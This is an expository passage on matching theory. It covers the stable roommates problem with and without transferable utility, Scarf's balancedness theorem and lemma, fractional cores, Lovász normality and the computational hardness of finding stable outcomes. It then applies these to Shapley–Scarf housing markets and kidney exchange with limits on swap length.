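Chiappori and colleagues left open whether duplication also helps when people can't pay each other. It does, and Tan's stable partition shows why. Suppose everyone in a roommates market has a twin with the same preferences, and nobody minds which of two twins they get. Suppose also, for now, that people rank their own twin last, just above being alone.

In the ring where Adam prefers Bruno, Bruno prefers Carl and Carl prefers Adam, pair each elder twin with the younger twin of the next person:

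- the elder Adam with the younger Bruno
- the elder Bruno with the younger Carl
- the elder Carl with the younger Adam

The elder twins have their first choices and would not leave. The younger twins have their second choices and could gain only by pairing with their first choices. But the younger Adam wants a Bruno, and one Bruno already has a Carl while the other would leave his partner only for a Carl. The same reasoning applies to the younger Bruno and the younger Carl.

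The same pairing works in any market if we start from a stable partition. Each elder twin gets the next person in the partition and each younger twin gets the previous one, while anyone alone in the partition pairs with their own twin. Nobody has a partner they like less than the previous person, so two people who blocked this matching would both prefer each other to the people before them in the partition, which Tan's second condition forbids. Twins turn the half-hour matches in Glitzner and Manlove's tennis example into full hours, just as the copies turn half-time pairs into full-time ones in the game with money.

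People may also rank their twins higher. In that case, before looking for the stable partition, we treat everyone they rank below their twin as unacceptable. The rest of the argument is unchanged. If someone would rather be alone than with their twin, both twins stay single when the partition leaves that person alone.

Without money, however, the result depends on people being exactly indifferent between twins. Suppose everyone slightly prefers a twin of their own age group, so the elder Adam ranks the elder Bruno just above the younger Bruno, and the elder Carl just above the younger Carl. In the matching above, the younger Adam is with the elder Carl but would rather have the younger Carl, who is with a Bruno and prefers any Adam, so the two leave together. No other matching is stable either, because the three elder twins now form an odd ring and so do the three younger ones, as in the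 case of the two trios.

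## The roommates problem as a game without transferable utility

The Bondareva–Shapley condition compares the total payoffs of coalitions, but roommates who cannot exchange money have no such totals. A game without transferable utility (NTU game) therefore specifies which combinations of individual payoffs each coalition can achieve. The American economist Herbert Scarf found a form of the balancedness condition that applies to these games.

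### Payoff lists instead of totals

An NTU game gives each coalition *S* a set *V*(*S*) of payoff lists, with one number for each member. Biró and Fleiner, in *Fractional solutions for capacitated NTU-games, with applications to stable matchings*, impose three conditions on these sets:

- *V*(*S*) is *closed*. If a coalition can get as near as it likes to a payoff list, it can also reach that list.
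- *V*(*S*) is *comprehensive*. If a coalition can achieve a payoff list, it can also achieve any list in which some members get less and nobody gets more.
- Some lists in *V*(*S*) give every member at least what he could get alone, and the payoffs in those lists have an upper limit.

Without closedness, even a one-player game could have an empty core. A player who could earn any amount below 1, but not 1 itself, could always improve on his payoff. Comprehensiveness simplifies the mathematics and adds only payoffs that nobody would choose.

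A coalition *S* blocks a payoff list if *V*(*S*) contains a list that gives every member of *S* more. The core is the set of lists that the whole group can achieve and that no coalition blocks.

In the three-person ring, 1 likes 2 best, 2 likes 3 best and 3 likes 1 best. Each person gets a payoff of 2 with his favourite, 1 with his second choice and 0 alone.

| Coalition | Best payoffs it can achieve |
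|---|---|
| Anyone alone | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 for person 1, 1 for person 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 for person 2, 1 for person 3 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 for person 3, 1 for person 1 |
| All three | (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 2) |

Comprehensiveness adds everything below these payoffs, so that, for example,

$$V(\{1,2\}) = \{(x_1, x_2) : x_1 \le 2,\ x_2 \le 1\}.$$

The three players together can do no better than form one pair, and the player left out can always block with the one who likes him best. For example, players 2 and 3 block the payoffs (2, 1, 0), because together they could get 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. Lower payoffs are even easier to block, so the core is empty.

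The payoffs are used only to rank each person's possible roommates. Scarf observed that changing a person's payoffs doesn't affect which pairings are stable as long as the order of those payoffs stays the same, so a favourite could be worth 100 instead of 2. With side payments, such a change could affect which pair is stable.

A TU game is the special case in which *V*(*S*) contains every list that adds up to at most *v*(*S*). A pair there can choose among many divisions, each better for one partner and worse for the other, whereas a pair in the ring has a single best list. Bludov and Musin describe an intermediate case, in which only one partner can receive the pair's payment and a bank charges a fee to transfer part of it to the other.

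### Scarf's theorem

In a balanced family, as in the game with money, players divide their time among several coalitions, and each player's shares add up to one. An NTU game is *balanced* if the whole group can achieve every payoff list that the coalitions of some balanced family could each achieve for their own members. If *x*ₛ stands for the part of the list *x* that concerns the members of *S*, the condition is

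$$x_S \in V(S) \text{ for every } S \text{ in a balanced family} \;\Longrightarrow\; x \in V(N).$$

In *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967), Scarf proved that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core.

The ring is not balanced, because the condition fails for the payoff list (1, 1, 1) when each of the three pairs has weight 1/2. Every pair can give both its members at least 1, since each gets his first or second choice. But the three people together can't achieve (1, 1, 1), because one of them always gets 0.

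For games with transferable utility, Scarf's condition is the same as Bondareva and Shapley's. When Adam, Bruno and Carl divide money, the same three pairs, each with weight one half, violate it.

Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, showed that markets for divisible goods are balanced. Suppose three traders own grain and oil, and any two of them could trade so that both reach a certain level of satisfaction. Each trader can instead split his goods in half and make a half-size trade with each of the other two. He ends up with an equal mixture of the two baskets he could have had from full trades. If people like a mixture at least as much as the worse of the two baskets in it, all three traders reach that level at once. Roommates who have to share a room full time can't mix partners like this.

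Shapley's paper also gave a new proof of Scarf's theorem. It uses a generalization of Sperner's lemma, a result about labelling the corners in a triangle cut into smaller triangles. *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (Bludov, 2026) uses a related argument to derive both Scarf's theorem and the linear programming theorem used in Bondareva's proof.

### Unbalanced games with a stable outcome

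An unbalanced TU game always has an empty core, but without transfers an unbalanced game can still have a stable outcome. For example, if person 2 in the ring instead ranks 1 first and 3 second, then 1 and 2 are each other's favourites, and pairing them is stable even though 3 still ranks 1 first.

| Pair | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 for person 1, 2 for person 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

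Every pair can still give both members a payoff of at least 1, and the three together can't achieve (1, 1, 1), so the game is unbalanced. But the matching that pairs 1 with 2 is stable, because each has their favourite partner and neither would leave for 3.

If all three people accept one another, the game is unbalanced whatever their preference lists, since each member of a pair gets at least their second choice. Yet six of the eight possible sets of lists have a stable matching.

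If the payoffs in the table were money that partners could share, 1 and 2 would earn 4, 1 and 3 would earn 3, and 2 and 3 would earn 2. Since 3 + 2 is more than 4, the core would be empty.

Louis Billera generalized Scarf's condition in 1970. Scarf counted every member of a coalition equally when adding up the weights. Billera let some members count for more than others, in proportions fixed in advance for each coalition, and proved that a game balanced under at least one choice of proportions has a non-empty core. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004) explain in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core* that the converse holds for games in which each coalition's best payoff lists lie on a flat surface, but not in general.

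Billera's counterexample has three players. Players 1 and 2 can divide 2 between them in any way. All three together can achieve (1, 1, 0) and nothing better, and the remaining coalitions can't give anyone more than 0. The core consists of (1, 1, 0) alone, because any other payoffs the whole group can achieve give 1 and 2 less than 2 in total. But the game is unbalanced, because 1 and 2 as a pair, with 3 alone, could achieve (2, 0, 0), which the whole group can't. The game stays unbalanced if the two players in the pair are weighted unequally. If player 1 counts for more, player 2 can make up his share alone, where he gets 0, and these coalitions still achieve (2, 0, 0). If player 2 counts for more, player 1 can do the same, and the coalitions achieve (0, 2, 0), which the whole group can't achieve either.

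Predtetchinski and Herings let the proportions depend on the proposed payoffs. In this example, they give more weight to whichever of players 1 and 2 gets less. At (2, 0, 0), player 1 then has to make up his share in a coalition without player 2, and no such coalition can give him 2. This rules out the troublesome family, and the same argument rules out its counterpart at (0, 2, 0).

Predtetchinski and Herings proved that an NTU game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced for some proportions of this kind. An earlier exact condition, due to Keiding and Thorlund-Petersen, required constructing auxiliary games. The newer condition avoids that, but it doesn't make it easier to find out whether a game has a non-empty core, because the proof that every such game satisfies the condition starts from a core outcome and builds the proportions around it. For roommates with strict preference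 lists, looking for odd rings is a much easier exact test.

### The fractional core

If players may divide their time among coalitions, there is always an outcome that no coalition blocks. A payoff list belongs to the *fractional core* if no coalition blocks it and every coalition in some balanced family can give its own members their listed payoffs. Players divide their time among these coalitions according to the family's balancing weights.

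The payoff list that showed the ring to be unbalanced, (1, 1, 1), also belongs to its fractional core. The three pairs, each with weight 1/2, can achieve it. No pair blocks it, because person 2 gets only 1 with person 1, person 3 only 1 with person 2, and person 1 only 1 with person 3. Each person's payoff of 1 is what they get with the worse of their two half-time partners, not the average.

Scarf's theorem follows from the fact that every NTU game has a non-empty fractional core. No coalition blocks a payoff list in the fractional core. If the game is balanced, the whole group can achieve any such list, so the list is also in the ordinary core. In an unbalanced game, such as the ring, the whole group may be unable to achieve it.

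### Scarf's lemma

Scarf proved his theorem using a lemma about two tables of numbers. Aharoni and Fleiner state the lemma in a general form in *On a lemma of Scarf* (2001). For roommates, both tables have one row per person and one column for each possible arrangement, either one person alone or a pair.

The first table has a 1 where the person takes part in the arrangement and a 0 elsewhere. The second records preferences. In each row, the smallest number stands in the column where that person is alone, and the largest numbers stand in the columns where somebody else is alone. The lemma guarantees non-negative weights on the columns that meet two conditions:

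1. For each person, the weights of the arrangements that include him add up to 1.
2. For every column, there is a row in which its number is no larger than that of any column with a positive weight.

For the ring, the second table can look like this:

| | 1 alone | 2 alone | 3 alone | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
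| Person 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the three right-hand columns, 2 marks a person's favourite and 1 his second choice, as before, and 3 marks a pair he doesn't belong to. *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* (Faenza, He and Sethuraman, 2023) uses the same numbers to illustrate the lemma but doesn't connect them to the roommates problem.

Giving each of the three pairs weight 1/2 satisfies both conditions. Everyone belongs to two pairs, so each person's weights add up to 1. In every row, the smallest number among the columns in use is 1, so each column must contain a number no larger than 1. The pair 1–2 has such a number in person 2's row, 2–3 in person 3's, and 3–1 in person 1's, and each column for a person alone contains a 0.

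Suppose instead that 1 and 2 are together full time and 3 is alone. For persons 1, 2 and 3, the smallest numbers in the columns in use are 2, 1 and 0. The numbers for the pair 2–3 are 3, 2 and 1, each larger than the corresponding minimum, so the second condition fails and 2–3 is the blocking pair.

Because outsiders are given large numbers, only a member can stop a pair from blocking. An outsider's number for the pair is larger than his number for any arrangement he takes part in. He must fill his time, so at least one column in use is an arrangement he takes part in, and it has a smaller number in his row. His row therefore can't satisfy the second condition for that pair.

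### Where the halves come from

Scarf proved the lemma with a procedure that finds the weights. For three people, the procedure keeps two sets of three columns. The columns in the *time set* can fill everybody's time, and those in the *preference set* meet the second condition. At each stage, the two sets differ in at most one column.

In each round, the procedure takes the column that is in the preference set but not in the time set and adds it to the time set, which forces another column out. It then drops that other column from the preference set too and replaces it with the only column that restores the second condition. It stops when the two sets are the same.

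In the ring, the time set starts with everybody alone. When 2 and 3 first pair up, their time alone runs out at the same moment, so either column could depart. The usual remedy is to change everyone's time by a tiny amount. Here we give person 3 slightly more time than person 2.

| Round | Column added to the time set | How people then spend their time | Column forced out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 2 and 3 together, 1 alone, 3 alone for a moment | 2 alone |
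| 2 | 3–1 | 2 and 3 together, 3 with 1 for a moment, 1 otherwise alone | 3 alone |
| 3 | 1–2 | each pair together half the time | 1 alone |

In the last round, for each minute that person 1 spends with person 2, person 2 spends one minute less with person 3. Person 3 spends the freed minute with 1, so 1's time alone falls by two minutes. He has no time alone left when he spends half his time with 2 and half with 3.

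In a circle of four, if 1 spent a minute more with 2, then 2 would have a minute less for 3, 3 would have a minute more for 4, and 4 would have a minute less for 1. Person 1 would gain a minute with one neighbour and lose one with the other, so the change could continue until 1 and 2 were together full time, as were 3 and 4. The members of a circle have to split their time in half only when the circle has an odd number of members.

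Larger coalitions can require smaller fractions. Biró and Fleiner give an example with six people whose only fractional-core outcome includes quarters. Three of them form a ring like the one above, but each pair also needs a helper. Each of the three helpers spends half his time helping a pair. The helpers can pair up with one another in the other half, and their preferences form another ring, so each divides that half into two quarters. Repeating this construction with 3*n* people produces fractions as small as 2⁻ⁿ.

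### From the lemma to Tan's half-matching

Aharoni and Fleiner derived Tan's half-matching from Scarf's lemma, without using Irving's algorithm. For roommates, the lemma gives each pair a fraction of time to spend together. In every pair that isn't together full time, at least one person's time is filled with partners he likes at least as much as he likes the other person in the pair.

For each pair that spends some time together, we draw an arrow pointing at a member whose time is filled with partners he likes at least as much as the other member. This pair must be his least preferred of those he uses, because he has no time left for anything worse. He has only one least preferred pair, so two arrows can't point at the same person.

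Suppose Adam and Bruno spend only part of their time together and the arrow points at Bruno. Bruno has filled the rest of his time with someone he prefers to Adam, say Carl. The arrow between Bruno and Carl can't also point at Bruno, so it points at Carl. Carl must then have filled the rest of his time with someone he prefers to Bruno. The trail continues until it returns to somebody already on it. That person must be Adam, because everyone else on the trail already has an arrow pointing at him.

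The people who divide their time therefore form closed loops, and each member prefers the next person to the previous one. If Adam and Bruno spend a share *s* of their time together, Bruno and Carl spend 1 − *s*, the next pair spends *s*, and so on. In a loop with an odd number of members, Adam spends a share *s* with each of his two partners, so *s* must be 1/2 for his shares to add up to 1. In an even loop, *s* can have any value, and setting it to 1 in every even loop creates full-time pairs and gives Tan's half-matching.

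Balinski's theorem gives a shorter proof. The lemma's solution can always be chosen so that it is not an average of other arrangements, and by the theorem, such a solution for pairs contains only halves and whole numbers.

### Which coalitions may form

The fractional core differs from the ordinary core only in allowing people to divide their commitment among several coalitions. A rule about which coalitions may form can therefore guarantee a stable outcome if it ensures that people can always replace these partial commitments with whole ones.

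Suppose a fractional-core arrangement is an average of several whole arrangements, in each of which everyone is in a single coalition or alone. Each whole arrangement uses only coalitions that the fractional one uses. Every permitted coalition has a member who, in the fractional arrangement, spends all his time in coalitions he likes at least as much. He is in one of these in each whole arrangement too, so he would not gain by joining the permitted coalition, and it cannot block. Every whole arrangement is therefore in the core.

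The mathematician László Lovász described the families of coalitions for which this always works, and called them *normal*. Suppose each coalition gets a colour, and coalitions that share a member get different colours. If someone belongs to four coalitions, those coalitions need four different colours. A family is normal if it never needs more colours than the largest number of coalitions any one person belongs to, and if the same is true of every smaller family made by deleting some of its coalitions. Lovász proved that a family is normal exactly when every way of dividing time among its coalitions is an average of whole arrangements.

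We can think of the colours as time slots. In the ring of three tennis players, each person belongs to two pairs, but the three pairs need three slots because any two of them share a player. The triangle is therefore not normal. If each pair plays for half an hour, each person plays for an hour, but the three matches take an hour and a half. This half-hour arrangement is also not an average of whole ones, because a whole arrangement has at most one full-time pair among three people, while the three half-time pairs add up to one and a half.

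With two men and two women, each person belongs to two pairs, and two colours are enough. One colour can go to Adam–Xenia and Bruno–Yara, the other to Adam–Yara and Bruno–Xenia. If each of the four couples spends half its time together, the arrangement is the average of these two matchings.

The same holds for any two-sided market, as we can see by colouring the pairs one at a time. Suppose Adam and Xenia are next, and Adam has red free while Xenia has only blue free. A trail from Xenia follows her red pair to a man, his blue pair to a woman, her red pair to another man, and so on. It reaches men only through red pairs, so it never reaches Adam, who has none. Swapping red and blue along the trail frees red for Xenia, and the new pair can be red. In a single group, the trail could reach Adam through a blue pair, and the swap would turn that pair red, so red would no longer be free for him.

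The requirement about deleting coalitions matters for Gale and Shapley's four roommates. Four people can form six pairs, with each person in three, and three colours are enough, one for each way of pairing everyone off. But deleting the three pairs that include person 4 leaves a triangle, so the family isn't normal. The preferences in their example have much the same effect as the deletion, because the other three people all rank person 4 last.

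A family of pairs is normal exactly when it is two-sided. An odd circle of pairs needs three colours even though each person in it belongs to only two pairs, so a normal family has no odd circles, and a family without odd circles is two-sided. For pairs, the rule therefore agrees with Abeledo and Isaak's result on which sets of acceptable pairs guarantee a stable matching.

All games with a given family of permitted coalitions have non-empty cores exactly when whole arrangements can always replace fractional ones. Biró and Fleiner credit this general theorem to Vasin and Gurvich and, independently, to Kaneko and Wooders, in *Cores of Partitioning Games*. Le Breton, Owen and Weber (1992), in *Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games*, showed that the condition on coalitions is equivalent to Lovász's normality. Kaneko (1980), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Cores*,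 had considered games with and without side payments together. Two-sidedness therefore guarantees a stable outcome both for buyers and sellers who bargain over money and for couples who can't.

The converse is that if a family of coalitions isn't normal, some choice of payoffs leaves the core empty, though other choices may not. The pairs among four people aren't normal, but most sets of preference lists still have a stable matching. The theorem also doesn't cover guarantees that come from restricting preferences, for example by requiring them to follow a shared ranking of pairs.

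Kaneko and Wooders call their conditions "extremely restrictive", but they allow some larger groups. For example, if villages lie along a road and only unbroken runs of neighbouring villages can cooperate, the permitted coalitions form a normal family.

### How hard it is to find a fractional solution

Scarf's procedure always finishes, but it may take a very long time. Each stage leads to exactly one next stage, so the procedure follows a path from a known starting point to an end that must exist. Computer scientists call the class of search problems with this guarantee PPAD. A problem is PPAD-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for any PPAD-complete problem.

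Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009), in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems*, proved that it is PPAD-complete to find the weights in Scarf's lemma, a core outcome of a balanced NTU game, or a fractional stable arrangement for coalitions of any size. Their result also rules out methods whose running time grows only moderately with the required precision, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. With transferable utility, linear programming finds a core outcome quickly when the earnings of all coalitions are given.

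Pairs are an exception, since Tan's method finds a half-matching quickly. Later work reviewed by Biró and Fleiner also provides fast methods when people can have several partners and different amounts of time. The problem becomes hard with groups of three. Chandrasekaran, Faenza and colleagues (2025) note in *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs* that the fractional problem is PPAD-complete even if no coalition has more than three members and nobody belongs to more than three coalitions.

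Scarf's procedure can be slow on easy problems too. Faenza and colleagues cite examples in which it takes exponentially many steps although another method finds the solution quickly. They also gave the first proof that it can be fast in an important case. For marriage markets, they found a rule for choosing which column to force out that keeps the number of steps polynomial. But they also constructed markets in which the fraction of stable matchings the procedure can reach shrinks exponentially as the market grows. This holds for any rule, as long as the preference table reflects people's actual preferences.

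In 2025, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the speed result from pairs to some games with coalitions of any size. In these games, each person corresponds to an edge of a tree whose edges all point away from a single root, and the permitted coalitions are the sets of people whose edges form a directed path. Scarf's procedure, with a suitable rule, finds a stable outcome in at most as many rounds as there are people.

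If the streets don't all have to lead away from one square, the town can also represent a marriage market. Men are streets leading into a central square, women are streets leading out of it, and each couple is a route through the square. We don't yet know whether Scarf's procedure is always fast in such towns, but Chandrasekaran and Kalathur (2026) give a different method that is fast in *Polynomial-time Stable Matching in Network Hypergraphs*. They found the key connection in a conversation with ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Max and then checked it themselves.

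The method represents each permitted coalition by a point and draws an arrow from *S* to *T* if some member of both prefers *T*. A stable outcome is then a kernel, which is a set of points with no arrows between them such that every other point has an arrow into the set. Earlier researchers had found a fast way to compute kernels for the diagrams these towns produce.

All these towns produce normal families, which raised the hope of a fast method for every normal family. *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* (Csáji 2026) shows that there is none unless every problem in PPAD has one. The proof builds normal families in which each coalition has at most three members and each person belongs to at most three coalitions. Normality guarantees a stable outcome with whole commitments, but finding one is as hard as finding the fractional solutions that Scarf's lemma guarantees.

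## Exchange: swapping houses and kidneys

If Adam has Bruno as his roommate, then Bruno has Adam. Trade doesn't have to be mutual, because Adam can get something from Bruno and give something to Carl. In 1974, Shapley and Scarf studied how this difference affects the core, using a market that *Matching markets* describes as arguably the simplest exchange economy imaginable. Each person owns one house, needs exactly one, and ranks all the houses, including their own. No money changes hands. A coalition blocks an allocation if its members could redistribute their original houses among themselves so that every member gets one they like better.

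### Top trading cycles

Suppose six people own houses. The table leaves out the houses they like less than their own.

| Owner | Houses they prefer to their own, best first |
|---|---|
| Adam | Carl's, Bruno's |
| Bruno | Dora's, Carl's, Adam's |
| Carl | Dora's, Adam's |
| Dora | Emil's, Carl's |
| Emil | Carl's, Bruno's |
| Finn | Emil's, Adam's |

Everyone points at the owner of their favourite house, possibly themselves. If we follow the pointing from any person, we eventually return to someone we have already passed, so there is at least one cycle. Each person in a cycle takes the house of the person they point at and leaves. The others then point at the owners of their favourites among the remaining houses, and so on until nobody is left.

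| Round | Who points at whom | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adam and Emil at Carl; Bruno and Carl at Dora; Dora and Finn at Emil | Carl with Dora's house, Dora with Emil's, Emil with Carl's |
| 2 | Adam at Bruno; Bruno and Finn at Adam | Adam with Bruno's house, Bruno with Adam's |
| 3 | Finn at himself | Finn with his own house |

This method, called *top trading cycles*, always gives an allocation in the core. Suppose a coalition could block the result, and consider a member who left no later than any other member. That person got the best house still available, so any house they like better belonged to someone who left earlier. Nobody in the coalition left earlier, so the coalition can't offer them a better one. Finn, for example, would like Emil's house or Adam's, but has nothing to offer that either of them prefers to what they have.

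Shapley and Scarf first proved that the core is non-empty by showing that the game satisfies Scarf's balancedness condition (Echenique, Goel and Lee, 2022, *Stable allocations in discrete economies*). Gale then pointed out that top trading cycles give a much simpler proof.

The longer proof shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose each person sets a standard for houses, and people divide their time among coalitions that can give all their members houses meeting those standards. Each person then spends all their time in houses that meet their standard, and each house has one occupant on average, because its owner's time also adds up to one. These shares of time form a fractional matching between people and houses. Because people and houses are two separate sides, as in a marriage market, the fractional matching is an average of whole ones. Any of those whole matchings gives everyone a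 house that meets their standard, so the game is balanced.

The owners form a single group, like the roommates, but the houses serve as the second side that the roommates problem lacks. This works because people care only about which house they get and trades can involve any number of owners.

### The same ring under two rules

In the house version of the three-person ring from the roommates problem, person 1 likes 2's house best, 2 likes 3's and 3 likes 1's, and everyone ranks their own house last. The top trading cycles algorithm ends after one round, with a three-way swap that gives everyone their favourite house.

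Suppose a rule now allows only two-way swaps. No allocation is then stable, because this is the roommates ring again. Whoever keeps their own house and the person who likes that house best would both rather swap with each other. The people, houses and preferences are the same as before, and the core is empty only because the three may no longer trade together.

The balancedness proof fails at the same place. If each pair swaps houses half the time, everyone spends half their time in their favourite house and half in their second choice. This is the average of two arrangements in which nobody splits their time, one where everyone gets their favourite and one where everyone gets their second choice. Both are three-way swaps, so the rule forbids the trades that could replace the half-time arrangement.

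A higher limit on swap size doesn't remove the problem. Suppose five people sit in a circle, and each likes the next person's house best, the previous person's second, and wants no other house. With no limit, a five-way swap gives everyone their favourite. If swaps can include at most three or four people, the only swaps everyone involved would accept are between two neighbours, which leaves at least one person out. For any limit, a large enough odd circle of this kind has no stable allocation.

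### Kidneys that are all equally good

Limits on swaps matter in kidney exchange. A patient may have a relative or friend who is willing to give a kidney but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. Two such patients can swap donors if each is compatible with the other's donor. Each patient and donor together play the role of a house owner, and the donor's kidney is the house. In 2004, Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed a version of top trading cycles for kidney exchange.

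But hospitals can't carry out arbitrarily long swaps. Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own relative has received a kidney. Each transplant takes one operation on the donor and one on the patient, so a two-way swap needs four operations at once and a six-way swap needs twelve. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (Csáji and Nguyen, 2026) describes a limit of three patient–donor pairs as typical. France has allowed swaps among up to six pairs since 2021, and *Online Stochastic Matchings* (2026) reports that liver programmes have recently performed six-way swaps. It also notes that allowing three-way swaps as well as two-way ones adds many transplants, while allowing longer swaps adds fewer.

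Roth, Sönmez and Ünver then studied a model that allows only two-way swaps and in which patients regard all compatible kidneys as equally good. Under this assumption, the ring no longer prevents a stable exchange. If patients 1 and 2 swap donors, patient 3 gets no kidney, but neither 1 nor 2 has a reason to leave. Two patients can block only if neither is getting a kidney, so an exchange is stable if no two of the patients left out can swap.

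The largest possible exchange is then always stable, so requiring stability does not reduce the number of transplants. A programme can also respect medical priorities by going down a ranked list of patients and promising a kidney to each one it can treat together with everyone already promised one. This never reduces the total, because whenever a two-way exchange is smaller than the maximum, some chain of new pairings treats two more patients without dropping anyone.

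### Patients who rank kidneys

Some kidneys are likely to last longer than others, depending on the donor's age and how closely the tissue matches. Klimentova, Biró and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Integer Programming models for the stable kidney exchange problem*, give several reasons why these differences may matter more in future. Pairs can increasingly contact each other directly and arrange their own swaps. Some patients with a compatible donor join a programme anyway, hoping for a better kidney. In the UK, patients can set a minimum kidney quality, so a patient could start with a high threshold and lower it in later rounds, losing time and perhaps health while waiting.

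Once patients rank kidneys, the ring is unstable again under a limit of two. Maximizing the number of transplants can also leave a patient worse off for bringing a better donor. *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (Biró, Klijn and colleagues, 2021) shows this with four pairs. At first, the largest exchange is a three-way swap in which patient 3 gets their preferred kidney, from donor 1. Patient 3 then finds a second donor, who can give to patient 4. The programme can now treat all four patients with two two-way swaps, but patient 3 gets donor 4's less suitable kidney.

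When lists are strict and swaps can have any length, top trading cycles never makes an owner worse off because their house became more attractive to others. When swaps are limited to a maximum length of three or more, even a core allocation can make a patient worse off because their donor became more attractive. In simulations by Biró and colleagues, however, this happened far less often with core allocations than when the programme maximized the number of transplants.

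### How hard it is to know

Irving's algorithm determines whether a stable exchange exists when only two-way swaps are allowed, but if three-way swaps are allowed too, no fast method can do this unless every problem in NP has one. Biró and McDermid proved this in *Three-sided stable matchings with cyclic preferences and the kidney exchange problem* for the case where three-way swaps can both take place and block. Their result holds even when the pairs fall into three groups, each able to give only to the next in a circle, as with certain combinations of blood types.

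The swaps that may take place can differ from the swaps that may block. A hospital might refuse to perform four-way swaps, for example, while four patients who know each other arrange one elsewhere. Karkus (2015) settled most of the remaining combinations of permitted and blocking swaps in *Hardness results for stable exchange problems*.

| Longest swap the programme performs | Swaps that can block | Does a stable exchange always exist? | Finding out whether one exists |
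|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Any length | Yes | Not needed |
| Two | Two-way | No | Fast |
| Two | Up to three-way, or any length | No | NP-complete |
| Any limit of three or more | Two-way, up to any limit, or any length | No | NP-complete |

Karkus's proof starts from an NP-complete problem, which we can describe as choosing one person from each department of a firm so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. The proof represents each department as an odd ring of patients, with one patient for each employee. Each patient has his own helper outside the ring, and the ring can be stable only if one of its patients swaps with his helper.

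The helpers normally take part in three-way swaps that give all three participants their favourite kidney, so they have no reason to block the exchange. But a helper who has left to rescue a ring would rather swap with the helper of any employee in another department whom his own employee doesn't know. If both helpers have left, they would block the exchange by swapping with each other. The exchange is therefore stable only if the employees whose helpers rescue the rings all know one another, so finding a stable exchange means solving the original problem.

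Even without any limit, stability makes it harder to treat many patients. Top trading cycles always finds a stable exchange, but Karkus proved that deciding whether some stable exchange treats everybody is NP-complete.

### Simulated kidney pools

Hard cases like Karkus's may be rare in practice. Klimentova and colleagues generated pools of patients and donors with realistic blood types and sensitization levels, which measure how many donors a patient's immune system would reject. They added a few donors with no patient of their own and gave each patient a random strict ranking of the compatible kidneys. They tested fifty pools of each size.

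| Limit on swaps | Pool sizes | Pools with no stable exchange | Transplants lost to stability, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 20 to 400 pairs | None of 50 at 20 pairs, 18 of 50 at 400 | About 5% at 20 pairs, 10% at 400 |
| Three | 20 to 180 pairs | None found | About 7% to 12% |
| Four | 20 to 60 pairs | None found | About 7% to 9% |

The losses are how much smaller the largest stable exchange is than the largest exchange of any kind. With a limit of three, the computer ran out of time on a few of the larger pools, so those results don't cover every pool.

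When only two-way swaps were allowed, stable exchanges became rarer as pools grew, as they do among random roommates. Allowing three-way swaps seems to have removed the problem. Three patients in a ring can then trade in a way that suits all of them, although three-way swaps also give patients new ways to block an exchange. The random rankings are a weakness of this test, because real patients would probably agree to some extent on which kidneys are best, and shared rankings tend to prevent cycles.

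The main difficulty in these pools is that avoiding blocking swaps reduces the number of transplants. With 100 pairs and a limit of two, the largest exchange had about five blocking swaps on average, and avoiding them all meant giving up five or six transplants. A compromise may be better. In pools of 50 or more pairs, giving up 5 percent of transplants removed a large share of the blocking swaps, and removing the rest meant giving up many more transplants per swap. As far as Klimentova and colleagues knew in 2020, no real programme had used stability as a goal.

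Baratto, Crama and colleagues (2025), in *Local stability in kidney exchange programs*, propose a weaker goal. A locally stable exchange may leave a blocking swap available only if nobody in that swap has been assigned a kidney, so no patient who has been assigned one can do better by leaving. If a ring makes a pool unstable, the programme may be able to leave out all the ring's members and find an exchange that is stable for everyone else. In the three-person ring, however, the only locally stable exchange under a limit of two is no exchange at all, because one person in any swap would rather swap with the person left out. Local stability therefore makes sense only alongside a goal of treating many patients.

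### When hospitals are the players

Even if patients regard all kidneys as equal, their hospitals may prefer some exchanges to others. A hospital with several patients wants as many of them as possible to get a kidney, and may keep some pairs out of the common pool to arrange swaps itself. The same applies to countries in an international programme.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C each have two patient–donor pairs, and no swap may include more than three pairs. Only three swaps are possible, and any two of them share a pair, so only one can take place.

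| Swap | A's patients treated | B's patients treated | C's patients treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C and A | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Hospital A prefers to work with hospital B, B with C, and C with A. This cycle leaves the core empty, even though no patient cares which kidney he gets.

An *altruistic donor*, who offers a kidney without having a patient in need of one, could solve this. Suppose A and B carry out their swap and the altruistic donor gives a kidney to one of C's patients. A already has kidneys for both its patients. C could get only one patient treated by working with B, so it no longer gains by tempting B away. Csáji and Nguyen propose that programmes keep a small reserve of such donors. The reserve works like the subsidy that stabilizes a group dividing money, but it provides kidneys instead of money.

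Csáji and Nguyen proved that, with two-way swaps, the reserve needs at most one donor for each odd circle of mutually compatible pairs, counting only circles that share no pair and have no compatible pairs between them. In the worst case, the number of donors needed grows in proportion to the size of the pool, whatever the limit on swap size. If compatibility is partly random, though, a pool is unlikely to contain many circles with no compatible pairs between them, so the number grows only with the logarithm of the pool size. Csáji and Nguyen proved the same logarithmic growth for any fixed limit above two.

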